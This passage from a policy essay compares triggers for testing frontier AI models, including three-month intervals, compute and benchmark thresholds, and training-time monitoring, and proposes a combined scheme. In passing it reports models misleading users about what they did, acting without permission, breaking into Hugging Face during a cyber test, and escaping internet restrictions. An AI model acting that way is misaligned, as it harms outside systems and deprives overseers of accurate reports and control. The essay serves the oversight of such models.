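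When a model stays the same but its tools improve, the company has to notice that something important has changed. METR's draft makes this easier by having the developer run light tests before it gives a model new tools. That works for tools the developer builds, but not for those that customers or other companies build later. A three-month rule covers both, as long as testers look for and use the best tools available.

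Google DeepMind tries to account for this in advance by testing a model with the kind of software people will probably build around it. After release, it reassesses later versions that have materially improved, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. It is unclear whether the same weights with new tools count as a later version. Even if they do, the duty to reassess ends when Google DeepMind deploys a more capable model, although people may keep building tools for the old one.

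### A model that never leaves the company

The three-month rule would first apply to the unreleased model in week 13, after its score had risen 26 points. How much a model can improve in that time depends on the pace of research. In April 2025 OpenAI implied that a jump like the one from o1 to o3 normally took about 20 weeks, so a model would make less than one such jump in three months. At five times the normal pace, it would make three.

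A capability trigger can fire much earlier, but only if the developer runs its benchmarks during training. Google DeepMind gives the end of a pretraining or post-training run as an example of when it might run them. A company that tested only then would discover the whole 42-point gain at once, in week 21.

A release trigger does not cover models that a developer keeps in-house. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows both the value of such a trigger and this limit. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had intended to release the model, so it had reason to test for this behavior. The company hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. If it had planned from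 the start to keep the results in-house, a rule based on release would have required no test. OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap, because it applies risk assessments to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

Models can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to them. In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after limited use by staff revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

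The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in all four triggers. They determine when a company must test a model, but these agents attacked during a test. An earlier trigger would only have made the test happen sooner. A company therefore needs some safeguards in place before training or testing begins, so the results can't determine when those safeguards start.

### Duties that begin during training

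OpenAI introduced duties of this kind after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher", a reference to the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

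A named model is an unusual threshold. It doesn't depend on a benchmark score or an amount of compute, and OpenAI's staff know what Sol can do. But the company does not say how it decides whether another model is equally capable, and outsiders can't compare Sol with a model they have never seen. It is also unclear when the duty begins for a model that starts below Sol's level and passes it during reinforcement learning. On a literal reading, the early part of that run would go unmonitored. OpenAI could avoid this, and may already do so, by classifying a run by the ability it expects the model to have at the end.

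OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it determined on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. That month it separately announced a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

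OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the stricter duties had begun on preliminary evidence alone. OpenAI had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the new requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. None of these decisions depended on a planned release or on how much compute had gone into the model.

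A month later, OpenAI proposed a broader rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies that argument earlier, to training rather than deployment.

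Under this rule, a developer would have to make its safety case before it knew how capable the run would make the model. That suits the unreleased model well, because the duty would apply in week 0 rather than week 6 or week 13. But the sentence does not define "frontier", and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

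By November the company had filled part of that gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and wider release, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The second stage matters most for a model that customers never receive. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group's approval is not always required.

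### Combining the triggers

METR's August 2025 draft had already combined most of these triggers. During development, the imaginary company runs light, possibly automated tests at points such as these:

- each twofold increase in effective compute
- the end of each post-training phase
- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities
- before the model runs significant internal operations
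- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

The company fully assesses the model before putting it on the market, and again whenever the model's capabilities or conditions of use change materially. The light tests can reveal such a change. METR left a blank for companies to justify the points they choose, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their original multiples.

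The draft handles all four hard cases better than any single trigger, but it has no maximum interval. If the 21 weeks of reinforcement learning count as one post-training phase, a trigger at the end of that phase comes too late to help. The company would have to notice the gain earlier through its benchmarks or its measure of effective compute, and it might not check either often enough.

A stricter combination would have the company run a cheap automated benchmark every two weeks and start full tests as soon as any of these conditions was met:

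- The score is at least 10 points above that of the last fully tested model.
- Three months have passed since the last full tests.
- Training compute has grown fourfold.
- Staff or customers are about to get access to a new version.

In the unreleased run, the score would be up 8 points in week 4 and 12 in week 6, when full tests would begin. In the worst case, a model gaining 2 points a week is just under the 10-point limit at one check and just under 14 at the next. If the full tests take four weeks and training continues, it gains another 8 points. The safety buffer must therefore be about 22 points, or 14 if training stops during the tests. A three-month rule alone would require a buffer of 34 points, or 26 with a pause. The company can also use each fortnightly test to check whether 2 points a week is still the right assumption.

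The maximum interval covers dangers the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, an automated programming test may not reveal that a model has become much better at advising on laboratory work. The compute trigger is a backstop for large pretraining runs, where it gives the earliest warning, and it still works if the benchmark stops distinguishing between models. In most periods, another condition would apply before the interval or the compute trigger.

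Much depends on the choice of inexpensive test. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI favours using perplexity, along with other evaluations, to define those thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives the actual next token an average probability of one in four (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 4.

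Perplexity gives the same information as the cross-entropy loss that Anthropic suggested in 2023, on a different scale, so it has the same limitation. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity fails to capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. In the hard cases, a perplexity threshold would miss the new tools completely and could miss most of the gain from reinforcement learning. It mainly tracks pretraining, so it is better suited as a backstop, and the "other evaluations" would have to detect the rest.

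### Cost, saturated tests and discretion

Frequent testing can slow development. In the 21-week run, the combined rule would require full tests in weeks 6, 12 and 18, and again before staff used the finished model. If training stopped for four weeks each time, the three tests during the run would add 12 weeks. Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule also suggests that rushed teams produce worse tests.

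The company can reduce this burden by continuing training while the model is far from danger and pausing only when a further 8 points could matter. It can also limit a full test to the abilities that might have changed. Smaller developers can start with low-cost preliminary tests and a general capability threshold, as in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders.

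Safeguards during training are a greater burden. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which would add about 10% to the total for a run that used half its compute on monitored inference. OpenAI also says that its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These burdens seriously disadvantage a company whose competitors don't share them, which OpenAI gives as a reason for shared standards. They are a weaker argument against a rule that applies to every company.

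A more technical problem is saturation, where a capability trigger can't fire because the last model already scored close to 100%. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, though the reason it gave was that Astra might have seen the older problems in training.

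Replacing a benchmark in this way solves the problem only if the company also runs the previous model on the new questions, since otherwise it has no baseline. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. A set of 20 problems is also small. Each problem is worth 5 points, so two lucky successes would look like a 10-point jump. Until the company has a larger replacement, it has to rely more on the maximum interval and the compute backstop.

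Discretion is harder to deal with, because someone has to decide whether an improvement is "material" or a model has "meaningful" new capabilities. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

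Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, and a 10-point rule could create a similar incentive if each test meant a long pause. A company might choose a benchmark on which its models improve slowly, or run it with weak tools. The incentive is weaker when the trigger leads only to more testing and a separate result determines the safeguards. Fixing the benchmark, settings and number of points in advance would also help, as would publishing the date and model version of every full test.

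Some judgement is still useful. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra based on preliminary evidence, and a company that had to wait for a fixed score might have acted later. A rule could therefore let a developer test or add safeguards earlier than the fixed conditions require, but make it get approval from someone outside the company to do either later.

A law could provide that outside authority. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. Regulators would then need access to unreleased models, or at least to the developer's test records, because they may be unable to verify the results a developer publishes. For example, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from the company's internal code and that nobody outside can verify them.
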